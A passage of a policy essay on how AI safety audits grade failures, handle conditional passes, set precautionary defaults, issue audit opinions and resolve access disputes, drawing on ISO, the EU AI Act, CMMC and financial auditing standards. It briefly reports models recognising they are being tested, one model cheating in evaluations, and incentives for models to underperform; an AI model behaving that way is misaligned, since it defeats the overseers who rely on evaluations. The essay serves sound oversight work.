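DNV uses "observation" for a finding that has no clear link to a requirement, and also for one "without clear evidence". Its clients don't have to investigate observations or respond to them. AI auditors shouldn't use the category for findings without clear evidence, because these include most ambiguous results. An auditor could file six harmful answers in 200 as an observation, and the developer would never have to supply the extra data. The ISO standard supports a stricter approach, since a certifier could classify a nonconformity as major when there is "significant doubt" that products or services will meet the requirements. Auditors therefore shouldn't record an unresolved doubt about an important safeguard as an observation.

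### What a certificate says about a model

AI companies can already obtain a certificate under these rules. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the standard for AI management systems, requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, choose controls and check whether the controls work. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) applies to the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, including what auditors need to know.

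Certification to either standard does not show that a model is safe. According to ISO, a management-system certificate shows that the system conforms to the specified requirements, works in practice and can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives". The organisation chooses that policy. Suppose a company's policy tolerates 10% harmful answers. If the company measures its model carefully, finds 9% and records the figure correctly, the management system has worked as intended, even though the same model would fail a 5% limit.

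This also limits how far AI auditors can borrow the two grades. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it undermines the management system, but an AI auditor also needs to know how much harm a failure could do. A single answer that explains how to culture a dangerous pathogen should count as major, even if it is a rare lapse in a well-run company.

The EU's AI Act goes further than management systems for some high-risk AI. Under its Annex VII, a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products, examines the developer's quality management system and also the technical documentation of the AI system itself. If the documentation leaves doubts, the body can proceed in steps:

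1. It may require the developer to supply more evidence or carry out more tests.
2. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
3. If all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters.

The body then issues a certificate or refuses one and gives detailed reasons. A certificate can carry conditions, but a condition can't replace a missing safeguard, because only a system that meets the requirements can be certified. If a certified system later stops meeting the requirements, Article 44 requires the body to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the developer takes corrective action within "an appropriate deadline" that the body sets.

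These powers are a good model for resolving ambiguous results because they give the assessor an option between accepting a weak test and rejecting the system. Few developers will encounter them soon. The full Annex VII procedure is mainly for biometric systems, and developers of most other high-risk systems on the Act's list assess their own systems. General-purpose models fall under the Commission's separate powers. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

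### The Pentagon's eighty per cent

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on how much a company may leave undone. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, sets one in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information. Level 2 has 110 requirements, according to the department. The software supplier Knox Systems explains that a company loses 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it misses and needs all 110 points for final status.

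A company that falls short can still get *conditional status* if it has a plan to repair the gaps. CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a copy of the federal regulation, gives the conditions for Level 2:

- The company scores at least 80%, which is 88 of the 110 points.
- Each missed requirement is worth only 1 point. The one exception is encryption that the company uses but that lacks federal validation, which costs 3 points.
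- The missed requirements don't include any of six that the regulation names, such as having a system security plan, escorting visitors and keeping logs of physical access.

A company that misses 22 one-point requirements scores 88 and can get conditional status, provided none of the 22 is among the six that disqualify it. Missing a single five-point requirement rules out conditional status, even though the company scores 105. If the department looked only at the score, a company could miss four five-point requirements and still qualify with 90 points.

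The company then has 180 days to repair the gaps and confirm the repairs in a new assessment of only the requirements it missed. If it doesn't, the conditional status expires. Under the regulation on outside assessments, which CustomsMobile also reproduces, the government can then use its standard contractual remedies, and the company is ineligible for new contracts that require this status. Snodgrass (2025), in *CMMC Update*, quotes nearly identical terms for self-assessments. According to Ancitus' *Plan of Action & Milestones*, an unofficial guide, the deadline can't be extended, and a company that misses it has to start a new assessment. Final status lasts three years from the date of the conditional status, so a slow repair doesn't extend that period.

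The department had practical reasons for the minimum score and the time limit. While the rules were still being prepared, the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity quoted an official named Ellis, who said that about 75% of companies had failed in the 200 or more assessments done by then, and that companies had taken "way too long" to close the gaps in their repair plans.

### A scheme on hold

Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) announced four phases over three years. The first, based on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. The second, based on outside assessment, was due a year later, but the Defense Department suspended it on 13 July 2026 and set up a task force to review the scheme. A memo of 3 September ordered contracting officers to remove all third-party assessment requirements from contracts, according to Washington Technology's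 *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports. The suspension was still in place when small contractors testified in Congress on 18 November.

Despite the suspension, the department still grants Level 2 companies conditional status and lets them defer requirements on the same terms, including the 180-day limit. But companies now assess themselves both at the start and after the repair, so anyone independent may not confirm that the repair took place. Washington Technology illustrates one risk of this with a company called Logzone, which gave itself a nearly perfect score that a defence department audit found wildly inaccurate. Logzone paid about $500,000 to settle the government's allegations.

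The department suspended outside assessments partly because of their cost to small firms. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company told Congress he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs. Cost is a much weaker objection for frontier AI, because the Illinois audit law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who can afford an independent check of their repairs. AI auditors should therefore adopt the department's scoring method but not its current reliance on self-assessment.

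### Why an average doesn't work

Suppose an auditor scores a developer from 0% to 100% on each of ten requirements. The developer scores 100% on nine, including record-keeping, staff training and incident reporting. It scores 0% on the tenth, safeguards to stop its model from helping with biological weapons, because an expert bypassed them in an afternoon. The developer's average is 90%, which looks excellent despite this failure.

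Averaging scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. This is sometimes reasonable. A developer that answers complaints slowly but has very good public documentation may serve its users about as well as one with the opposite pattern. But if a model will help someone make a pathogen, good training records do nothing to stop them.

Giving an important requirement more weight offers only limited protection. With a pass mark of 80%, a developer that completely fails one requirement but fully meets the rest will still pass unless the failed requirement carries more than a fifth of the total weight. At most four requirements can carry that much, so an audit with five indispensable safeguards can't protect them all by weighting. Weighting also makes it hard to see which failures would block approval. If one failure should block approval whatever the other results, the criteria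 should make that requirement mandatory.

Developers could reasonably object to a long list of mandatory requirements, because every test sometimes fails a system that is good enough. If each of ten tests does so 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a good enough system will fail at least one test about 40% of the time. With three tests, the figure is about 14%. The list should therefore contain only requirements whose failure could lead to severe harm, and the tests for them should be large enough to make mistaken failures rare.

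### A rule with two parts

An auditor can combine a few mandatory requirements with a score for the rest. Under the rule below, the developer must clearly meet every mandatory requirement and earn at least 8 of 10 points on the others. A developer that does both but still has gaps gets a *conditional pass*, which lapses unless the developer repairs the named defects by a fixed date. The requirements, points and results in this example are invented.

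| Requirement | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts find no general way past the safeguards against mass-casualty weapons in an agreed number of attack campaigns | Mandatory | Met |
| The model gives harmful answers to no more than 5% of dangerous requests | Mandatory | Met |
| The developer can withdraw the model within an hour | Mandatory | Met |
| Staff review flagged conversations within a day | 2 points | Not met: takes a week |
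| A manager approves every filter change | 2 points | Met |
| The developer reports serious incidents within three days | 2 points | Met |
| Reviewers get training twice a year | 1 point | Met |
| Public documents describe the model's known weaknesses | 1 point | Met |
| Staff can report concerns anonymously | 1 point | Met |
| The developer answers users' complaints within 30 days | 1 point | Met |

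The developer meets all three mandatory requirements and earns 8 points, just enough for a conditional pass. If it had also missed a one-point requirement, it would have had to fix something before release.

The next table compares this developer with two others. The simple average counts every requirement equally.

| Developer | What it misses | Simple average | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
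| A | Review of flagged conversations | 90% | 8 of 10 | Conditional pass |
| B | Safeguards against mass-casualty weapons | 90% | 10 of 10 | Fail |
| C | Review of flagged conversations and approval of filter changes | 80% | 6 of 10 | Fail |

Developers A and B have the same average but should clearly get different verdicts. Developer C fails because it is slow to notice misuse and doesn't control the filters meant to prevent it, though neither problem would be fatal alone. Whoever writes the criteria should also give related requirements enough combined weight that missing several of them brings the score below the minimum, as it does for Developer C.

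The points are value judgements, and another panel might reasonably give training two points and incident reporting one. A public authority should therefore set the points before the audit, as with the acceptable failure rate.

An undecided result on a mandatory requirement doesn't count as met. The developer can't use a conditional pass to put off the missing evidence, because a repair plan is for a known defect and the auditor doesn't yet know whether there is one. (What precautions should apply in the meantime depends on the default verdict.)

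### Harm before the repair date

A conditional pass lets people use a system with a known defect. The CMMC rule on deferred requirements adds no restrictions during the 180 days it allows for fixing the defect. That delay may be acceptable for a contractor that uses encryption without federal validation, but a widely used AI model can do a lot of harm in six months.

Suppose developer A's system flags 1,000 conversations a day, and ten of them come from people seriously misusing the model, a different ten each day. If staff review conversations within a day and then close the accounts, about ten such people have access at any time. If review takes a week, about 70 do. The delay gives these people about 3,600 extra days of access in total over a 60-day repair period (10 people per day × 6 extra days each × 60 days), and 10,800 over 180 days.

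The auditor should therefore attach interim limits that deal with the specific defect. It could require the developer to suspend every flagged account automatically until someone has read the conversation. This would stop the misuse at once, although around 7,000 accounts would be suspended at any time and nearly all of their owners would be innocent. Those suspensions would give the developer a strong commercial reason to speed up its reviews. Releasing the model to only one-seventh of its intended users would be less reliable. It would bring the 70 people back to about ten if misuse fell in proportion, but people with bad intentions may be the most eager to sign up.

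A conditional pass is acceptable if the system with its interim limits is about as safe as a fully compliant one. If no limit can make it that safe, the auditor should refuse the pass, however short the repair period. This is also the main reason to exclude mandatory requirements from conditional passes. Developer B might offer to block all questions about biology until it improves its safeguards. That may well work, but the auditor would have to test the system with the block in place before approving it.

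Models with downloadable weights need a stricter rule, because neither a new limit nor the approval's expiry would affect copies that other people already hold. An auditor could give a conditional pass for access through the developer's own servers, but the developer should finish all repairs before releasing the weights.

### Serial extensions

The other danger is that the condition is never enforced. A developer might ask for 60 more days because the repair is nearly finished, and then ask for another extension. By then many businesses may depend on the model, which makes withdrawing approval harder than refusing it would have been. An auditor that hopes for repeat business has a further reason to grant the extension.

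A plan alone is weak protection against this. On 3 November 2026, the US Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two defence contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the government alleged the companies had failed to implement corrective action plans and had submitted inaccurate assessments. The alleged false claims covered almost seven years. The allegations were settled without a court finding, but the case shows how long a planned repair can go undone when no one enforces it.

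CMMC's fixed deadline is better than the "appropriate deadline" in the AI Act, which leaves a notified body free to allow a long delay. The contractor's status expires on day 180 unless an assessment has confirmed the repair, so nobody has to decide to withdraw it. An AI audit approval could likewise name the date on which it lapses, and a developer that missed the date would need a new audit. If the auditor caused the delay, it could extend the date once, provided it explained the extension publicly and kept the interim limits in force.

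But 180 days is too long for frontier AI. If GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, had received a conditional pass at release, the deadline would have fallen around October. By then OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A developer could replace each model before its conditional pass expired, then get a new conditional pass for the same defect in the next version. The review team in the invented case could stay a week behind for years without the developer missing a deadline.

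To prevent this, the auditor should record a defect in the developer's procedures against the developer, not against one model. If the next model arrives before the defect is repaired, the original deadline should apply to it too. If the defect remains after that deadline, the developer shouldn't get a second conditional pass for it, much as DNV upgrades a minor nonconformity that persists. A deadline of 60 or 90 days would be reasonable for hiring and training reviewers. For repairs that take longer, such as rebuilding a monitoring system, the developer can finish the work before release or keep operating under limits that the auditor would accept permanently.

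Strict deadlines may tempt developers to rush a repair or claim that it works when it doesn't, so the auditor should verify the result independently, using new test items if the repair affects a test. The auditor should also recheck any related requirement that the repair could have damaged. A CMMC follow-up would miss such damage because it covers only the original gaps. For example, if developer A speeds up its reviews by giving staff 20 seconds per conversation, it will meet the one-day requirement but may let more misuse through.

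## When doubt remains: the default verdict and the audit report

An auditor can run every planned test, ask the developer every question and still not know whether the system is safe enough. For such cases, the criteria need a *default verdict*, a rule for what happens while the doubt lasts. One default could let the developer release the system until someone shows that it is dangerous. Under a *precautionary default*, the developer has to hold the system back, or protect it as if it were dangerous, until there is good evidence that it isn't.

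Developers face the same choice when their own capability tests end in doubt, and several have chosen precaution.

### A trial that ended just under the limit

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a higher level than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the relevant threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule it out. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described the worry as help for a novice terrorist.

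Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's safety policy required stricter protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The second condition put the burden of proof on the developer.

Part of the evidence came from a controlled trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *Claude 4*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's results, gives average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the group with Opus 4. The improvement was 2.53 times, below the limit of 2.8.

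Opus 4 would have passed under a bare threshold, but the groups were very small. If the ±13 points are 95% margins, the interval for the improvement runs from about 1.4 to 4.4 times. If they are standard deviations among nine or so participants, it runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 times. The limit lies inside the interval in both cases, so the result would have been undecided under the three-verdict rule.

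Anthropic judged 2.53 "sufficiently close" to the limit, which seems right but isn't a rule others could apply. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 1.70 and did not get the stricter protections. If the ±13 points are 95% margins and both models shared a control group, the interval for Sonnet 4 would also have reached past 2.8. Anthropic did have other evidence, since Opus 4 did better on tests related to acquiring viruses and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried, while Sonnet 4 improved only modestly. An auditor would still want the company to put a number on "sufficiently close" before the trial.

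It is also unclear how much a larger trial would have settled, because drafting a plan is only a stand-in for obtaining a weapon. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg use the Opus 4 decision to ask whether such tests measure the danger at all.

The default changed how Anthropic protected the model, but the company still released it. Separate AI models called classifiers monitored its inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic offered rewards to people who found ways past them. It also had more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights, such as requiring two people to authorise access. The company reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, so the doubt was only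 about which of two levels applied.

A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* couldn't see how a model that had "reached ASL-3" differed from one that the company treated as if it had. The protections are the same, but the company has found a danger in the first model and hasn't finished checking for one in the second. Auditors should state in their report which case applies.

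### Other precautionary ratings, and a case without one

OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025. It lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the product as "High" for biological risk and switched on the safeguards for that level (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). In February 2026 it took the same precaution for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*).

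The default had greater consequences for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed the model as Critical. It planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

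Astra's doubtful status therefore lasted 25 days and ended in a finding that justified the precaution. This case is not a sound basis for estimating how often precaution proves necessary, because companies announce when they apply a stricter level, but outsiders seldom hear about close results where a company decided not to.

Outsiders can at least see the issue in one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since a model might help a well-funded group with a known weapon without being able to help it invent a new one.

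But "not crossed" could mean that Anthropic had good evidence the model was below the threshold, or only that it lacked proof the model was above it. Under the policy that applied to Opus 4, only the first would have been a reason to avoid stricter protections, but Anthropic had rewritten that policy by the time of Mythos 5. An auditor should ask the company which it means and what result would have changed its judgement.

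### Whether doubt should count against the developer

The usual argument for precaution is that a wrong release can do far more harm than a needless delay, a difference the loss ratio expresses. Raman and colleagues recommend erring on the side of safety when data are limited, and prefer setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now to setting better ones after harm has happened.

A second argument for a precautionary default is that it gives developers better incentives. Suppose a system's true rate of harmful answers is 8%, over the 5% limit. Under the three-verdict rule, this system fails a 200-request test about 43% of the time and a 1,000-request test about 97% of the time. If undecided results counted as passes, it would have a 57% chance of passing the small test and a 3% chance of passing the large one. Its developer would then have an incentive to argue for the small test, supply poor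 logs and answer questions vaguely. Under a precautionary default, the developer of a safe system gains from a larger test and can usually help the auditor run one.

Precaution also lets a developer practise. Anthropic wanted to find the faults in its new protections before it was certain to need them.

The main drawback is false alarms. If people ask a model 10 million harmless science questions a day and the extra filters wrongly block 0.5% of them, that is 50,000 blocked questions a day, perhaps to prevent a danger that doesn't exist. Anthropic accepts that some false alarms are inevitable and exempts vetted organisations from certain blocks, though exemptions help a university laboratory more than a student working alone.

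Precautionary ratings also stop showing which models are dangerous if a company treats every new model as High. The company may then have little reason to finish its investigation, because "treated as High" is no more burdensome than a finding of High and sounds better. A precautionary default therefore needs a deadline for the developer to either produce the missing evidence or accept the worse rating as final.

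Competition may weaken voluntary defaults. A developer that treats doubt as a pass avoids filters and delays, and its more careful rivals may feel they have to follow. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacks adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The default for Opus 4 also added only moderate computing costs in Anthropic's tests of the filters. OpenAI's pause in August is better evidence that a company will accept a burdensome default, although OpenAI could choose how long it lasted.

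Given these objections, a public authority should set the default and keep it proportionate, but doubt should still not count as a pass. For severe harms, the developer should have to apply the mildest measure that would make the release acceptable if the worst defensible reading of the result were true. That could be a filter or, if nothing milder is enough, withholding the model. For minor harms, a warning to users and closer monitoring may be enough. If the decision is whether to fine the developer, the burden of proof should move to the regulator.

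### Four situations and three opinions

A default verdict determines what the developer may do, but the auditor also has to tell readers what the evidence supports. Financial auditors separate these tasks by giving an opinion on a company's accounts and leaving investors to decide whether to buy the shares.

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish edition of an international standard, gives auditors three alternatives to a clean opinion. The choice depends on whether the auditor has found an error or lacks evidence, and on whether the effects are *pervasive*, meaning roughly that they reach beyond one part of the accounts. The last column of the table applies the same scheme to AI.

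| What is wrong | How far it reaches | Opinion | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known error | Limited | Qualified: the accounts are fair "except for" the error | Staff take a week to review flagged conversations |
| A known error | Pervasive | Adverse: the accounts are not fair | Experts get past the safeguards against biological weapons in an afternoon |
| Missing evidence | Limited | Qualified: fair "except for the possible effects" of the gap | The developer has lost the filter logs for one small regional service |
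| Missing evidence | Pervasive | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion | The auditor can't confirm that it tested the version the public uses |

Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 was in effect a disclaimer, because the model's awareness of being tested cast doubt on every result.

In a financial audit, an error confined to one part of the accounts is "pervasive" only if that part is a substantial proportion of the whole, or if the error concerns a disclosure that readers need to understand the accounts. AI auditors should also consider potential harm, as in the grading of nonconformities, and treat an error or gap that could lead to severe harm as pervasive however small its share of the test.

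Both the Irish standard and its American counterpart, PCAOB's *AS 3105*, forbid the phrase "subject to" in a qualified opinion because it is too weak. "The system passed, subject to further testing" has the same fault, since readers will remember that the system passed.

Several other rules carry over well:

- A disclaimer mustn't hide a known problem. An auditor who can't give an opinion on the whole still has to report the errors it found.
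- An auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the whole may not add a clean opinion on one part. A developer whose safeguards nobody could verify shouldn't get a separate pass for staff training in the same report.
- In extremely rare cases, the auditor must disclaim an opinion even with enough evidence about each separate uncertainty, because they may interact. This may be less rare in AI. A better harness might raise a model's score and also make the model more likely to recognise a test.

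The PCAOB also distinguishes evidence that can't exist yet from evidence that someone failed to keep or hand over. Nobody can prove today how a lawsuit will end, so the auditor can still give a clean opinion if the evidence supports management's estimate. But if the relevant records once existed and the company deleted them under its retention policy, the auditor has to consider a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. Similarly, an AI safety auditor shouldn't withhold a pass merely because nobody knows what attacks people will invent next year. But if the developer deleted its filter logs after 30 days, that is a gap in the evidence, even if it deletes all its logs on that schedule.

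### When the developer refuses access

Under the international standard, an auditor whose client blocks part of an audit first asks management to remove the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor usually tells the people who oversee it, such as the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. If no other way exists and the possible effects are limited, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. The PCAOB states more directly that the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit.

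An AI auditor could follow these steps if, for example, a developer withheld a model's reasoning traces. It might learn enough from extra tests with and without an incentive to underperform. If not, it shouldn't withdraw silently, because the developer could then hire someone else and the public would never know. AI auditors need someone to notify, as in Ireland, where auditors who leave a company generally have to tell IAASA, the national supervisor, within a month and give the reason.

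Brundage and colleagues go further, recommending that auditors "make adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as established practice. In law, an adverse inference means assuming that withheld evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it.

The two standards support only a weak version of this. Under ISA 705, an auditor can give an adverse opinion only after obtaining sufficient evidence that the accounts are wrong. A refusal leaves the auditor without that evidence, so the result is a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. AS 3105 likewise reserves an adverse opinion for accounts that the auditor judges are not presented fairly, and treats missing evidence separately. ISA 705 comes closest to an adverse inference where it states that restrictions by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk. Such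 restrictions give the auditor a reason to look harder elsewhere, but not grounds to report fraud.

Refusal is still evidence. Suppose 90% of developers with something to hide would refuse to hand over their filter logs, and 30% of honest ones would too, for fear of leaks. If the auditor thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a hidden problem, a refusal should raise this to about 43%. The auditor should be much more worried, but a report that announced a hidden problem would be wrong more often than right. (These percentages are invented.)

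Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood, describes the resulting dilemma in a LessWrong post. If assessors give their best guess when a developer withholds information, any developer with unusually bad results is better off hiding them. If assessors mark the developer down for withholding it, readers can't take the rating at face value. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated AI companies, initially gave Google a poor score for security because Google disclosed little about its security, which made the site less credible to some people at Google DeepMind.

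A precautionary default avoids much of this problem. The auditor writes that it could not determine whether the safeguards work and that the developer refused to supply the logs. The developer doesn't get approval, because it hasn't shown that it meets a mandatory requirement. The developer gains nothing by hiding a bad result, and the auditor hasn't claimed to know what the logs contain.

The reason for the refusal matters less to this outcome than Brundage and colleagues imply. Even if a developer has a legal duty to keep some data secret, the auditor still lacks the evidence, so the opinion should be the same. A good reason should reduce the auditor's suspicion and may justify more time to find another form of access. The paper suggests several, such as letting a few auditors work at the company on monitored devices. It also recommends that independent mediators settle access disputes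 quickly, so that no one can delay the audit by arguing.

### What the report should contain

*Audit Cards* offers a template for reporting the context of an evaluation. Three principles apply throughout: auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations. The template also has six features, and auditors should give more detail under each when a result is unclear.

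| Feature | What to add when the result is unclear |
|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Who graded the disputed answers, and any ties they have to the developer or its rivals |
| What they evaluated | The exact version, settings and filters, and when the finding expires |
| How they evaluated it | The decision rule, every defensible reading of the result, and the runs they excluded |
| Access and resources | What they asked for, what they received, and what the developer refused |
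| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, and who asked for each retest |
| Review and communication | The questions and answers, the developer's objections, and how to appeal or report an error |

The paper scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they covered each item, from 0 to 2. Limitations scored highest, averaging 1.30, while access and resources averaged 0.35 and integrity 0.15. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that admitted having no outside review and explained why could get full marks for that item. Readers most need the lowest-scoring items when a result is unclear, because these help them judge whether more access or a different auditor might have settled it.

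A reading is defensible if it fits the criteria that everyone knew before the test. METR set a good example of reporting several readings when it treated cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways. If all the defensible readings lead to the same verdict, the auditor can give that verdict. If they don't, the result is undecided and the default applies. A developer that wrote a vague safety framework could have written a clearer one, though it may find this rule harsh.

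For each excluded run, the report should give the reason and show the result with and without it. "We removed 12 runs because of a server fault" doesn't show whether the removal affected the result. If a test has a simple limit of ten harmful answers, and the count is 6 without those runs and 11 with them, the exclusion changed the outcome, and the reader should be able to judge whether the fault explains the difference.

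The audit report should place the developer's objections next to the auditor's replies, which is easier to follow than a long rebuttal at the end. Brundage and colleagues recommend including company responses in the final record where appropriate, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

The report should also define which changes would require a new evaluation. *Audit Cards* gives examples, including substantial further training and a new deployment context. There is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be, so the auditor has to set limits in the report. A fixed expiry date is also useful because attackers improve even when the system stays the same. If a later report reaches a different opinion, PCAOB's rule for updated reports is a good model. It requires the auditor to give the date and type of the earlier opinion and explain what changed.

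Most people will see only a summary of the audit report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company could publish one with the auditor's statement that it is fair. A summary reading "3% harmful answers, against a limit of 5%" would be accurate but unfair if the verdict was undecided. The auditor should approve a summary only if it includes the verdict and the interval.

### Appeals

Before issuing a modified opinion, financial auditors tell the people who oversee the company what they intend to write and why, which gives the company a chance to supply more information. The company's response goes to the auditor who made the judgement, but an appeal should go to someone else, because people who have defended a decision for weeks have trouble seeing what is wrong with it.

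The appeal panel should exclude anyone who ran the test, graded the answers or approved the verdict, and anyone with ties to the developer or a rival. It could ask whether the auditor followed the published rules and got the facts right, and whether a reasonable auditor could have reached the same conclusion from those facts. It shouldn't replace the auditor's judgement merely because it would have chosen differently. If the dispute is about the measurement, the panel could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating audits in this way to check their quality.

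A developer shouldn't be able to submit a repaired system on appeal, because a repaired system needs a new test. The default verdict should stay in force until the panel decides. Otherwise, a developer could release a doubtful model by appealing, and would benefit if the panel were slow. A deadline of a few weeks for the panel's decision would protect developers with a good case from long delays.

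If only developers can appeal, the panel will never hear about wrong passes, because developers have no reason to contest errors in their favour. The panel will also create a wrong pass whenever it overturns a correct failure. Regulators should therefore be able to appeal against a pass, and the panel should review some randomly chosen passes on its own initiative. The developer's employees and outside researchers could submit evidence, but letting anyone start a full appeal would give rivals an easy way to cause delay.

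### A verdict for the invented case

Suppose the plan for the invented safeguard test allowed only 200 requests. The developer disputes two of the six harmful answers because they contain nothing beyond school chemistry. The auditor rereads all 200 answers by the developer's standard and finds four harmful. The verdict could then read as follows.

> The developer claims that version 4.2 of its chat model gives harmful answers to no more than 5% of dangerous requests. The auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion on this claim because the test was too small to support an opinion. Between 3 and 5 June, the model gave 6 harmful answers to 200 requests, so the 95% interval for the true rate is 1.1% to 6.4%. By the developer's standard there were 4 harmful answers, and the interval is 0.5% to 5.04%. Both intervals include 5%, so the result is undecided under either standard. The auditor excluded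 no runs. The developer answered all nine of the auditor's questions, and the annex reproduces its answers. The auditor also found that staff take a week to review flagged conversations, while the criteria allow one day. Under the default published before the test, the developer may not release version 4.2 to the public but may continue its trial with 500 vetted users. Any further test must use at least 1,000 new requests, and its report must include this result. This report covers version 4.2 with the filter settings of 3 June. It expires on 30 September, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its filters. The developer or the regulator may appeal within 14 days, and the restriction stays in force during an appeal.

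The second interval ends at 5.04%, so the developer will probably complain that it only narrowly missed a pass. That is true under the developer's own reading, and the right way to find out whether that reading would change the verdict is to run a larger test. The developer could still truthfully advertise a rate of 3%, or even 2%, so its contract with the auditor should require it to quote the verdict whenever it quotes either figure.
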